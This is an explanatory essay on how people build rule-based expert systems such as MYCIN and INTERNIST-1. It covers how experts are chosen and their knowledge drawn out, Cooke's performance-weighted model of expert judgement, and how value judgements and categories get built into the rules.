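# How Human Choices Shape Hand-Built Knowledge-Based AI Systems and the Values They Carry

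## What a knowledge-based system is and how people build one

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules, which people usually write by hand. If the program does a specialist's job, such as diagnosing an infection or checking that a computer order includes every part it needs, people call it an expert system. Researchers built the first of these programs in the 1960s, companies spent heavily on them in the 1980s, and rules of the same kind still run inside ordinary business software. People chose every fact in such a program, worded every rule and decided how much weight to give it, so the program contains their mistakes and preferences as well as their expertise.

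Much ordinary software also contains expertise. A payroll program includes a lot of tax law, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik point out in *Expert Systems* (1986), but its programmers decided in advance what it can do with that knowledge. If they wrote the same tax rules into a knowledge-based system, an employee could also ask it how two more deductions would change their tax bill.

This flexibility comes from dividing the program into a knowledge base, which holds the facts, rules and categories, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. Early versions of DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, did not cleanly separate them. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from the Stanford group, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code, and the team had to rewrite the code to add a new element or isotope. Once the team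 moved such facts into a separate store, adding one became trivial.

### One rule and one patient

MYCIN, which another Stanford team began in the early 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with an infection. Doctors often have to choose before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, because full identification takes a day or two and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* lists the clues they have in the meantime: how the organism takes up a dye, its shape, and whether it grows with or without oxygen. MYCIN's rules used clues like these to guess which organism it was, with a degree of certainty for each guess.

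Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* includes one of these rules, RULE037, which covers an organism whose identity is still uncertain. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of the standard dye test), rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in oxygen), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

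The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. It is the personal judgement of the expert who supplied the rule. The patient's data carry certainty factors too. Shortliffe runs a shortened version of the rule on an organism whose stain is certain (1.0), whose rod shape is likely (0.8) and whose growth in oxygen is less sure (0.6). The inference engine checks the conditions one at a time and would drop the rule if any scored 0.2 or less, but all of them pass. The engine takes the lowest score, 0.6, as its confidence in the conditions together and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, so it records enterobacteriaceae for this organism at 0.48.

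Changing one condition can change a rule's conclusion. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle gives the neighbouring RULE036, which has the same stain and shape but an organism that grows without oxygen. Its conclusion is bacteroides, a different bacterium, with a certainty factor of 0.6.

An inference engine can work from the data to conclusions (forward chaining) or from a question back to the data that would answer it (backward chaining). MYCIN mostly works backward. It starts with the question of whether the patient has any organism that needs treatment. The engine finds the rules that could answer that question, turns their conditions into new questions, and repeats the process until it reaches something no rule can supply, such as the part of the body a sample came from. Then it prints a question for the doctor. The program requests laboratory results straight away, however,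 because the doctor may have the report to hand. If the doctor types UNKNOWN and no other rule supplies the answer, the engine ignores the rule that needed it.

In van Melle's sample consultation, the patient is Fred Braun, 55, with a gram-negative rod growing in his blood. The doctor answers about fifty questions, and one answer is an admitted guess, with a certainty of 6 out of 10, that the organism entered through the gut. MYCIN then lists four likely organisms, all enterobacteriaceae, and recommends 119 mg of the antibiotic gentamicin every eight hours for ten days. At any question the doctor can type WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. Typing WHY again prints the rule that called for that one. The explanations go no deeper because, as Bobrow and colleagues note, MYCIN has no model of how diseases cause symptoms. The program also contains no record of why the expert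 chose 0.8.

### Who builds it, and in what order

The domain expert knows the subject. The knowledge engineer questions the expert and puts the answers into a form the program can use. The user, a hospital doctor in MYCIN's case, gets advice from the finished system and normally did not help build it.

MYCIN's knowledge engineer was Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student. Much of its medical knowledge came from Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician. Convenience and personal conviction shaped some major early decisions. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that the group first planned a program to monitor prescriptions and flag bad ones. They switched to a consultation program partly to avoid linking three separate computers. The new plan also suited Cohen's strong belief that a medical aid should suggest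 treatment as well as a diagnosis. After trying another format, they wrote the knowledge as if-then rules, partly because Cohen and Axline found rules easier to follow and criticise.

Bobrow and colleagues give the stages of a project in this order:

1. Identification. One or two knowledge engineers and a group of experts find a suitable problem, collect five to ten test cases, and work out who the users are and what an acceptable answer looks like.
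2. Conceptualization. A single expert solves some examples while the engineers write down, in half-formal language, what they think is going on. The engineers then try to solve a case by following their own notes, and the expert points out what they missed. Other experts come in after several rounds of this.
3. Prototyping. The team builds a version that handles the core of the problem, fully expecting to throw nearly all of the code away.
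4. User interfaces. These eat more effort than outsiders would guess. In the Dipmeter Advisor, an oil-exploration system, the interface took 42 percent of the memory, and the knowledge base and inference engine together only about 30.
5. Testing and redefinition. Friendly users try the system, and what they run into can change the team's idea of what it is for.
6. Maintenance. Somebody has to go on correcting and extending the knowledge base for as long as people rely on it.

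Much of the work goes into a loop that runs through the later stages. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that on MYCIN, the expert told the engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer made the change and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. They discussed any problems, then the expert tried new cases until something went wrong, and the loop began again. They stopped when a substantial number of cases ran without problems.

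Some experts wanted to see similar rules before writing a new one, though the team had assumed they wouldn't need to. This was largely because the program asked them to rate each rule's certainty from 1 to 10. Experts who found that hard wanted to judge whether the new rule was stronger or weaker than existing ones. Presumably this made later ratings closer to earlier ones than they would otherwise have been.

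All of this conflicts with the idea that an engineer simply extracts what an expert knows. Bobrow and colleagues reject that idea outright, writing, "Knowledge is an artifact, worthy of design." Somebody has to decide how deep the representation goes, where its limits lie and when it stops applying.

### From DENDRAL to learned systems

Edward Feigenbaum, who began DENDRAL in 1965 with Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, came to believe that early AI researchers had been wrong to look for general methods of reasoning that would work on almost any problem. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that a program's problem-solving power comes primarily from its specialist knowledge and only very secondarily from its method of inference. People seemed to work the same way, since a chess master is unlikely to also be an expert algebraist.

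The paper opens with PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests. Its builders kept MYCIN's inference engine but replaced the rules about infections with 55 rules about lungs, which they drew from an expert and 100 chosen cases. This took less than 50 hours of the expert's time. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched expert interpretations roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be. This is decent evidence that an inference engine can be reused in another field if somebody supplies new knowledge. It is weaker evidence that PUFF was right about lungs, because its diagnoses were checked against expert opinion, and any prejudice the program shared with the expert would have counted as agreement.

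Businesses became interested in expert systems. The best-known commercial system was R1, later called XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and a group at Carnegie Mellon University built to check and complete orders for DEC's VAX computers. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that investment in expert systems came to around $1 billion in 1985 alone. More than 7,500 people attended the field's main international conference that year. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reproduces a market forecast that expert-system revenue would grow about elevenfold by 1990.

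The growth did not come, and the usual explanation is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slow and expensive work of getting what experts know into a program correctly and in usable form. The DENDRAL team had run into it by 1970. XCON grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years of work. By Bobrow and colleagues' count, somewhat under 40 percent of the added rules made major refinements to the system's knowledge. About 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and another 15 percent extended the task to cover things like laying out cables.

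PUFF's fifty hours and XCON's fifty person-years differ partly because PUFF was still an early version and borrowed a finished engine. XCON also had to keep up with changes in DEC's catalogue, whereas lungs stay the same from year to year, so its knowledge base was never going to be finished. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Communications of the ACM attributes much of the bust to maintenance, because companies that had bought software to automate expertise found they needed to hire new experts to maintain it, and few could afford to. Senator also stresses brittleness, meaning that the programs gave unreliable answers to cases at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. The MYCIN researchers concluded that they had underestimated the intellectual effort a good knowledge base takes.

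From the 1990s, researchers turned increasingly to systems that learn from data, and today's language models take their knowledge from uncurated text on the internet. Hand-written rules survived under other names. Gaines traces them to the "business rules" layer of corporate software and describes an expert system at a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly. The staff called the system "Phil in a box" because it did 40 hours a month of monitoring work previously done by Phil, a specialist who took early retirement in 1993.

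### Errors, value judgements and categories

What a builder puts into a knowledge base can be wrong or open to dispute in different ways. An invented example is a program that helps nurses advise parents by telephone when a child has a fever.

One of its rules allows a dose of paracetamol every two hours, but the minimum gap should be four hours. This is a factual error, and a pharmacist with a reference book can correct it without asking what anybody prefers.

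Another rule sends a child to hospital if their temperature passes 39°C. Lowering the threshold to 38.5°C would catch a few more serious infections, but many more families would spend a night in a waiting room unnecessarily. Even if the builders knew exactly how many of each to expect, they would still have to decide how many unnecessary nights are worth one infection caught early, and no measurement can settle that. The threshold therefore contains a value judgement about which mistake is worse, even though the rule looks just like the paracetamol rule, a condition with a number in it.

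The same program sorts the causes of fever into infection, recent vaccination and overheating, so a child who is reacting to a medicine fits none of its categories. Even if every rule were true and every threshold sensible, a nurse could not ask the program about drug reactions, because it has no term for them. This gap comes from the choice of categories, and correcting the existing rules one by one will never reveal it.

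MYCIN had real examples of the last two. It recommended treatment for some organisms it rated as less likely if their presence would significantly change the choice of drug, a policy that trades some unneeded treatment for fewer missed infections. Its first version did not consider viruses or fungi, and the team added them only when it began work on meningitis. In 1975 the program could record 65 characteristics of patients, cultures, organisms and drugs, and Shortliffe called it "dubious" to assume that these covered everything clinically relevant.

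A team that looks only for factual errors will miss disagreements about trade-offs. DEC's staff sorted each reported problem with R1 under one of five headings: a wrong description of a component, wrong configuration knowledge, incomplete configuration knowledge, bad input data, or confusion on the part of whoever reported it. A missing category might just fit under incomplete knowledge, but a disputed trade-off has no place on the list, except perhaps as the reporter's confusion. This probably did little harm for computer orders, since DEC and its customers both wanted a machine that worked. But if a hospital had used the same list for MYCIN, it would have had no heading for a doctor's complaint that the program was too quick to treat.

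## Choosing which experts to learn from

MYCIN's policy of treating some less likely infections came from particular doctors, and other doctors might have treated more or fewer of them. So even before anyone writes a rule, the choice of experts determines much of a system's policy.

Bobrow and colleagues give the usual advice on choosing an expert. The expert should deal with the problem routinely and have solved it many times, and must be able to explain what they are doing. They also need plenty of time for the project and a strong personal interest in its success. Bright beginners and people who merely have a theory about how to handle such cases are unsuitable. The advice is sensible, but half of it selects for something other than knowledge. It would exclude an excellent specialist who was overworked, inarticulate or sceptical of computers, and a sceptic might have quickly pointed out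 where the rules stop working.

### INTERNIST-1 and Jack Myers

INTERNIST-1, which a University of Pittsburgh team began in the early 1970s, diagnosed illnesses across all of internal medicine. Its expert was Jack Myers, who had chaired the university's department of medicine for fifteen years. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes him as having a photographic memory and spending 20 hours a week in the library, and reports that the best clinicians consulted him about their hardest cases. Myers had tired of administration and wanted to work on computer diagnosis, so he recruited a computer scientist, Harry Pople, rather than being recruited himself.

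Pople first had Myers think aloud over difficult cases and built a program that reasoned from the causes of disease, but it ran far too slowly. At Myers's suggestion, the team switched to disease profiles, which are lists of the findings that occur in each disease. Each finding has an evoking strength from 0 to 5, which rates how strongly it suggests the disease, and a frequency from 1 to 5, which rates how often patients with the disease have it. Myers dictated at the terminal while an assistant typed.

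The program depended less on Myers's own knowledge than this suggests. He refused to rely on his memory and allowed a finding into a profile only if two separate groups had reported it in their own patients. Volunteers, many of them students and junior doctors, drafted profiles by reading 50 to 250 articles over two to four weeks. The frequencies came from those articles, but the evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians, and Myers led the seminar that reviewed each draft and reconciled its numbers. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) calls the numbers "judgmental" because the medical literature mostly lacked true quantities.

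The same paper reports a test on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, as a firm conclusion or its leading candidate. The hospital's own clinicians got 28, and the specialists who had discussed the cases in print got 35. INTERNIST-1's score is impressive for one knowledge base covering so much medicine, but the team used only cases whose diagnoses were already in the program, and they judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

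In *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction*, Nunzia Giuse and colleagues (1993) tested whether different doctors would write the same disease profile. They gave seven internists the same 109 articles and asked each to profile an abscess near the kidney. All seven chose the same finding 78.6 times more often than chance would predict. The study suggests that a strict procedure can make the choice of author matter less, at least for facts already in print. It does not support Miller's stronger conclusion that, with standard methods and enough clinical expertise, arbitrary individuals could be expected to produce the same descriptions. Agreement can be well above chance and still be incomplete, the project had picked the articles, and the findings most likely to appear on everyone's list were those that most patients with the disease have.

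Myers wrote in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that internal medicine had become "vastly too large for any single person to encompass". This was partly why he wanted a program, yet the program depended heavily on him. When Pople designed a richer successor in the 1980s, Myers said that he had already spent ten years on the knowledge base and did not have another hundred to give. He and Miller kept the old knowledge base and built a simpler program around it.

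### MYCIN's handful of colleagues

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and labelled his printout of its rules "What Mycin Knows". In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he proposed a more accurate label: "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

The new label omits Cohen and Axline, MYCIN's first medical experts. Presumably Clancey had a later version in mind, since Victor Yu was one of the two main writers of the meningitis rules, which the team added in the late 1970s. Whose judgement went into a rule therefore depended partly on who was working on the project when it reached that disease. The word "our" also matters, because Clancey came to think that the computer scientists had been doing medical science themselves when they formulated new concepts and causal models. Shortliffe was both a knowledge engineer and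 a doctor, so he can't be classed as only one or the other.

### How people come to count as experts

Builders generally looked for people whom others already regarded as experts. Gaines argues in *Positive Feedback Processes Underlying the Formation of Expertise* that this reputation can begin with luck. People learn by handling problems, and those with a reputation are given more problems to handle. The effect is especially strong in medicine, because seriously ill patients want doctors of very good standing, and fear of legal liability also leads to cases being sent to such doctors, who then learn from the hard cases they get. Sociologists call a related pattern the Matthew effect: well-known scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for the same discovery.

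Gaines modelled this with two experts who start out equal. Each problem requires a certain piece of knowledge. An expert who lacks it guesses, and learns it if the guess succeeds. The community at first chooses between the two at random, then gradually favours whoever has succeeded more. The experts never share what they learn. Within 300 problems, one of them almost certainly gets all the work, and chance alone determines which. That expert's knowledge approaches 100 percent of what there is to know, while the other's levels off at about 36 percent.

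The winner does know more by the end, so a builder who picks the recognised expert is not mistaken about their knowledge. But if the model is right, the loser's ignorance is weaker evidence of a lack of ability, and an expert's knowledge reflects the cases that reached them. Myers may be an example, since a doctor whom colleagues consult about baffling patients may have a less exact sense of how often an ordinary cough is nothing serious.

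Gaines shows only that feedback of this kind is enough to produce experts; he did not fit the model to the careers of real ones. He also does not say that talent is irrelevant, and where people differ in ability, the same process tends to pick out the abler ones. The 36 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that experts never communicate, whereas in practice publications and seminars spread some of their knowledge.

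### When experts disagree

A team that learns from only one expert may not find out that others disagree. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, an oil-exploration system, discovered late in the project that the expert behind their first knowledge base worked in a very different style from a number of others in the field. Bobrow and colleagues think teams can avoid this surprise by watching other experts solve the same test cases early in the project.

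*Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts* (Mittal and Dym, 1985) recommends using a diverse collection of experts. It argues that relying on one expert makes it difficult even to judge whether the task suits an expert system, let alone to acquire the detailed knowledge. The article is openly anecdotal. Mittal also worked on PRIDE, a Xerox system for designing the paper-handling parts of photocopiers, where no single engineer could have supplied the whole knowledge base. Some engineers knew one way of moving paper and some another. Some could produce a plausible design but could not work out whether it would meet the requirements, while others spent their time analysing their colleagues' designs.

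Before writing any code, PRIDE's team wrote down what it had learned in a document of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices. The experts passed it around and corrected errors and omissions. This kind of review works well when experts know different things, but it may not settle disagreements about what to do among experts who know the same things.

Suppose two paediatricians are advising on the telephone fever program from the previous section. One would send every feverish baby under six months to hospital, and the other only those under three months. The builders could pick one of them, which is quick and keeps the rules consistent, but a nurse using the program would not learn that the other view existed. They could instead ask the two to talk until they agree. If the doctors settle on four months, that might be a considered compromise or whatever the more senior or more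 stubborn one would accept. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists dominating personalities and halo effects among the risks of bringing experts together.

The builders could also keep both rules. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, describes a way of storing rules that allows this. Each rule gives the usual conclusion and the circumstances in which it doesn't apply. If two rules conflict over a four-month-old, the program can work out two sets of conclusions, each consistent in itself, and show both to the nurse, who then has to decide between them during the phone call. Alternatively, somebody can write a further rule that gives one of the two priority in such cases, and that person makes the decision instead of the nurse.

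### Cooke's classical model

When experts disagree about a quantity, a team can combine their answers numerically. The simplest method gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he and colleagues first proposed in the late 1980s, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

The test consists of questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will. Hanea and Nane give the example of asking about vaccination rates a month before the only report containing them comes out. For every question, each expert gives three numbers: a 5th percentile (a value with a 5 percent chance of being too high), a median, and a 95th percentile. They give the same three numbers for the questions the team really cares about.

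These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. Write *p* for each expected share, *s* for the share of true answers that actually landed in the interval, and *N* for the number of questions. The analyst computes

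I = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

over the four intervals. For an expert whose probabilities are accurate, 2*N*I roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of getting a value at least as large as the expert's by bad luck alone, so a score near 1 is good and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The score for each question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the interval's share of the whole plausible scale. The analyst averages these scores over the questions.

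In an invented example, three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Expert A's ranges are typically 60 points wide (such as 20, 50, 80), expert B's are 30 points wide (35, 50, 65), and expert C's are 10 points wide (45, 50, 55). The second column of the table shows how many true answers fell in each of the four intervals, from lowest to highest.

| Expert | True answers per interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Equal weight |
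|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 70% | 33% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 30% | 33% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 | 33% |

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores if calibration reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. The software tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. In this example, the cutoff is assumed to fall between C's calibration and B's. The cutoff also helps keep experts honest, because it lets them expect their best long-run score when they state what they really believe.

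C sounds the most knowledgeable of the three and has the highest information score. But six of the ten true answers fell outside C's ranges, when about one should have.

Now the team asks what percentage of children with a certain set of symptoms will need a hospital bed. A answers 10, 40, and 70; B answers 35, 50, and 65; and C answers 75, 80, and 85. The model spreads each expert's probability evenly within each interval, then averages the three distributions using the weights. With equal weights, the chance that more than 70 percent of the children need a bed is 35 percent, nearly all of it from C. With performance weights, it is about 5 percent. If C is right this time, the team will have discarded the only good answer by using performance weights.

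### Does weighting by performance work?

The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane call this one of its main assumptions and advise asking both kinds of question in exactly the same format, since people who are good at one type of estimate may not be good at another. The assumption is hard to check because teams ask experts about things nobody can measure, and the true answers rarely become known later.

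*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore used the test questions alone. It covered 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the results, but reusing the questions favors performance weights. For a fairer comparison, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 percent of the questions, scored the forecasts on the remaining 20 percent, and averaged over every way of making the split. Performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

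Whether performance weighting beats equal weighting depends on how the forecasts are scored, however. On questions that were not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with a calibration score about 75 percent as high. They won because they were about twice as informative and the comparison multiplies calibration by informativeness. That multiplication builds a value judgement into the model, since someone who prefers a wide range that usually contains the truth to a narrow one that misses more often could look at the same results and choose equal weights.

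Earlier checks were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng extended this approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the model has to predict the answer to that question. They also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those published earlier for the same studies. The objection about bias seems right, but both it and much of the favourable evidence come from the model's inventor.

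A later analysis by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of getting a single best prediction from several experts. Taking the median of an equally weighted combination of the experts' distributions gave 29 percent less error than averaging their medians. Weighting the experts by performance increased the reduction to 43 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them into one distribution, which a team can do without testing anyone.

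The larger question may be whether to count every expert at all. Across the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's. Somebody had selected all of these people as experts, so reputation was evidently a poor guide to whether their stated ranges could be trusted. A test gives a less famous specialist, like the loser in Gaines's model, some chance to be heard. Selection is still a problem, because somebody has to invite the panel and write the questions. Hanea and Nane advise consulting a couple of experts about the questions, and those experts then cannot serve on the panel.

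Builders of a knowledge-based system can use the method to get estimates, such as how often a symptom accompanies a disease, but not to decide which conditions belong in a rule. They also can't use it to settle a value judgement like the one in the fever threshold, because there is no known answer to test anyone against.

### One expert or several, and who is missing

The best argument for a single expert is coherence. One person uses terms consistently and has some sense of how a new rule compares with the last, and the team doesn't have to settle an argument before every change. Working with one expert is also much faster. A committee could take all of PUFF's 50 hours to agree on what counts as mild lung disease. But even one person isn't perfectly coherent. Doyle notes that the same informant often gives different answers to a repeated question, depending on the day of the week, their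 mood and what the engineer asked just before.

Several experts cover more of the subject than one, as PRIDE's engineers did, and expose one another's habits. They may also make the system more legitimate, since people are more likely to accept rules that their own branch of the profession helped to write. Myers's reputation gave INTERNIST-1 instant credibility among doctors without a panel, though not necessarily among others. It seems reasonable to build the first version with one expert and bring in others before the categories and numbers become hard to change. The case for several people is much stronger when a decision depends on which mistake is worse, because one expert's consistency is no evidence that anyone else shares their preferences.

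Adding more experts of the same kind still leaves out other people, such as the system's users. Clancey recalls that the MYCIN team thought of knowledge as passing from experts through engineers to users. The team assumed that users' knowledge was "incomplete and naive" and did not consider that the knowledge base might belong to both users and experts. Gaines, drawing on a study of experts in mineral exploration, instead describes a client who questions the advice and supplies more facts until both sides accept the result.

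A nurse who answers the fever line every night knows which questions frightened parents misunderstand, and a records clerk knows which boxes on the admission form people leave blank. Both would qualify as experts on those parts of the problem under Bobrow and colleagues' criteria, which are routine practice and an ability to explain it. Cooke's method would also let a nurse take the same test as a consultant.

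Patients have a different claim to be consulted, since they live with the results of a diagnostic program's trade-offs. INTERNIST-1 gave every finding an import score from 1 to 5, based on how important it was for a diagnosis to explain it. The program stopped once every unexplained finding scored 2 or less. If the team had rated itching at 2, a consultation could end with the itching unexplained, even if it was the reason the patient had come. Miller's account of who wrote and reviewed the profiles mentions students, junior doctors, faculty and outside clinical experts, but no patients.

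## Drawing knowledge out of experts

Once a team has chosen its experts, it has to find out how they do their work, and experts are often bad at explaining this. Gaines, in *Designing Expert Systems for Usability*, lists eight ways an account of a skill can fail. Experts may be unaware of what they do, or unable to put it into words. A listener may not understand the words, or may understand them and still be unable to do the job. The account may leave out part of the expert's usual surroundings that the method depends on. It may contradict what the expert actually does, or include superstitions, meaning habits that neither help nor harm. The expert's good results may also come from something in the situation that they don't control.

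An engineer who only writes down what the expert says will miss some of what the expert knows and record superstitions along with the rest. According to the review *First generation expert systems* (1988), builders often overvalued textbooks and experts' claims about how they solve problems. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divides elicitation methods into studying the tasks that experts normally perform, interviewing them, and giving them artificial tasks that reveal their reasoning without necessarily asking about it.

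### Interviews

Nearly everyone starts with an interview. In an unstructured one, the expert talks about the subject in whatever order seems natural, while the engineer takes notes and follows up on anything interesting. In *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide to these methods, Shadbolt recommends unstructured interviews for building rapport and getting an overview. But they tend to cover the subject unevenly, because experts can dwell on topics whose importance they exaggerate and skip ones that bore them.

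In a structured interview, the expert first spends about ten minutes outlining the task: the possible outcomes, what affects the choice between them, and the main rules. The engineer then goes back over each rule with fixed questions. The engineer asks "Why would you do that?" to turn a statement into a rule, and "Is that always the case?" to find out how far the rule extends. Asking what would happen if a condition were false produces rules for other situations, and asking about an unusual case brings out exceptions. The engineer repeats this until the expert has nothing to add.

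In one of Shadbolt's transcripts, a geologist explains that coarse crystals mean a rock cooled slowly, deep underground. The engineer's rule is that if the grain size is large, the rock is plutonic (formed at depth). The rule leaves out the cooling, so a program using it could not explain why grain size matters. The geologist also calls colour "a good indicator" of how much quartz a rock contains, and the engineer writes that if a rock is light-coloured, it has a high quartz content. Shadbolt expects later sessions to refine such rules. If nobody does this, the program will treat colour as a more certain sign of quartz than the geologist did.

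Interviews can only collect what experts can put into words. They work badly when the expert is recognising patterns, or making decisions so routine that they seem like hunches. Asked about such a decision, an expert may reply that it is obviously the right thing to do. Shadbolt also finds it common for experts to make a valid decision and then justify it with a spurious reason. That is probably worse for the knowledge base than no answer, because an expert who admits to not knowing gives the engineer a reason to try something else.

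### Thinking aloud

In protocol analysis, the expert works on a case while describing what they are thinking. The engineer records and transcribes the session, then marks the facts, actions and inferences in the transcript. A second expert can supply the commentary instead, or the first can comment afterwards while watching a recording.

Shadbolt prints part of a session with a geologist who is identifying a rock. The geologist notes the coarse grain and some big crystals, and almost immediately names the rock as Shap granite, explaining, "I know it just because everybody's seen SHAP GRANITE". It is a typical teaching specimen. The geologist then describes it at more length, mentioning pink crystals, clear quartz and small black flakes of biotite. An engineer would naturally turn these features into a rule for granite, but we can't tell from the transcript whether the geologist used them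 to identify the rock or recognised a familiar specimen and then described it.

Thinking aloud is a good way to show the order in which an expert does things and when they use a particular piece of knowledge. It also lets the engineer check whether experts do what they say they do. But sessions are slow and tiring, so a team can only get through a few cases, which makes it hard to extract general principles. The engineer may also not realise that a geologist performed the same test on two rocks for different reasons. Talking can even make experts perform worse. Drivers who consciously monitor their gear, engine speed and steering drive worse, and Shadbolt thinks some expert decisions suffer in the same way.

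Teams can't easily stage an emergency, so for jobs like firefighting Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method. The expert recounts one real incident, and the engineer then goes back through it with them three times. The first pass establishes the timeline, the second covers what the expert saw and heard at each decision, and the third covers what might have gone differently. A session takes about two hours. The method depends on the expert's memory, which can be unreliable. Shadbolt has seen experts from very busy workplaces tell a story fluently and then become confused about the timeline because they had merged several incidents into one.

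### Card sorts and ladders

For a card sort, the engineer writes the names of things in the field on cards. The expert sorts the cards into piles, names each pile, and then sorts them again on a different basis, continuing until they can't think of another. Shadbolt's example uses 18 igneous rocks, which a geologist sorted in seven ways, including by grain size, colour and density. The engineer records in a table which pile each rock went into and can read rules from it. The rule for andesite has seven conditions, several of them redundant.

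Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite went into the same pile all seven times, so no rule from this table can tell them apart. The table also puts rhyolite in the coarse-grained pile, though volcanic rocks like it are normally fine-grained. This looks like a mistake by the geologist or whoever typed the table, and rules based on it would repeat the mistake. Sorting is fast and can show experts structure they had never put into words, but it doesn't capture the order in which they work or their caveats. Shadbolt advises recording the session because experts mutter many of these caveats while they sort.

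In laddering, the engineer starts from one item and uses fixed prompts to find related ones. Asking for examples moves down the hierarchy, asking what several items have in common moves up, and asking for alternatives moves sideways. The engineer draws the answers as a tree while the expert watches and corrects it. This works very well in fields that have a clear hierarchy. In other fields, the tree may impose one anyway. Even in geology, the engineer has to decide whether "coarse-grained" is a class of rocks or a property of each rock.

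The methods can also give different answers. Dacite is fine-grained in Shadbolt's card sort but medium-grained in his laddering interview. The card sort is right by the usual definition, yet the engineer's tree produces a rule that identifies dacite partly by its medium grain. Granodiorite is coarse-grained in the card sort and medium-grained in the interview. A team that used only one of the methods would have had no particular reason to doubt its results.

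### A small repertory grid

Repertory grids come from the psychologist George Kelly's work on how people see the world. The engineer shows the expert three examples and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer supplies the two ends of a scale, and the expert rates every example on it. The engineer then repeats the process with another three examples.

Suppose a paediatrician does this for the telephone fever program from earlier sections. The doctor is shown flu, meningitis and a vaccine reaction, and says that flu and the vaccine reaction can wait, while meningitis needs help now. That contrast becomes one scale, and three more comparisons give three more. The ratings in this invented grid run from 1 (the first description fits) to 5 (the second fits).

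| Scale | Ear infection | Flu | Meningitis | Vaccine reaction | Heatstroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait – needs help now | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Looks fairly well – looks very ill | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Starts slowly – starts suddenly | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Infection – other cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

To compare two rows, the engineer adds up the differences between their ratings, ignoring minus signs. If the total is *D* and there are *n* pairs of ratings, the match is

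100 × (1 − *D*/4*n*) percent,

because 4 is the largest possible difference for each pair. The top two rows differ only for flu, by 1, so they match at 95 percent. Urgency matches suddenness at 75 percent and cause at 50 percent.

The 95 percent match suggests a rule that children who look very ill need help now, and perhaps another that children who look fairly well can wait. The engineer asks for a counterexample. After some thought, the doctor mentions a six-week-old baby with a fever, who may look well but needs to see a doctor urgently. The second rule would have been dangerous for this baby. Adding the baby as a sixth column, rated 5 for urgency and 1 for appearance, cuts the match to 79 percent.

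Columns can be compared in the same way. Ear infection and flu match at 88 percent, so the engineer asks what distinguishes them, and the doctor adds a scale for ear pain.

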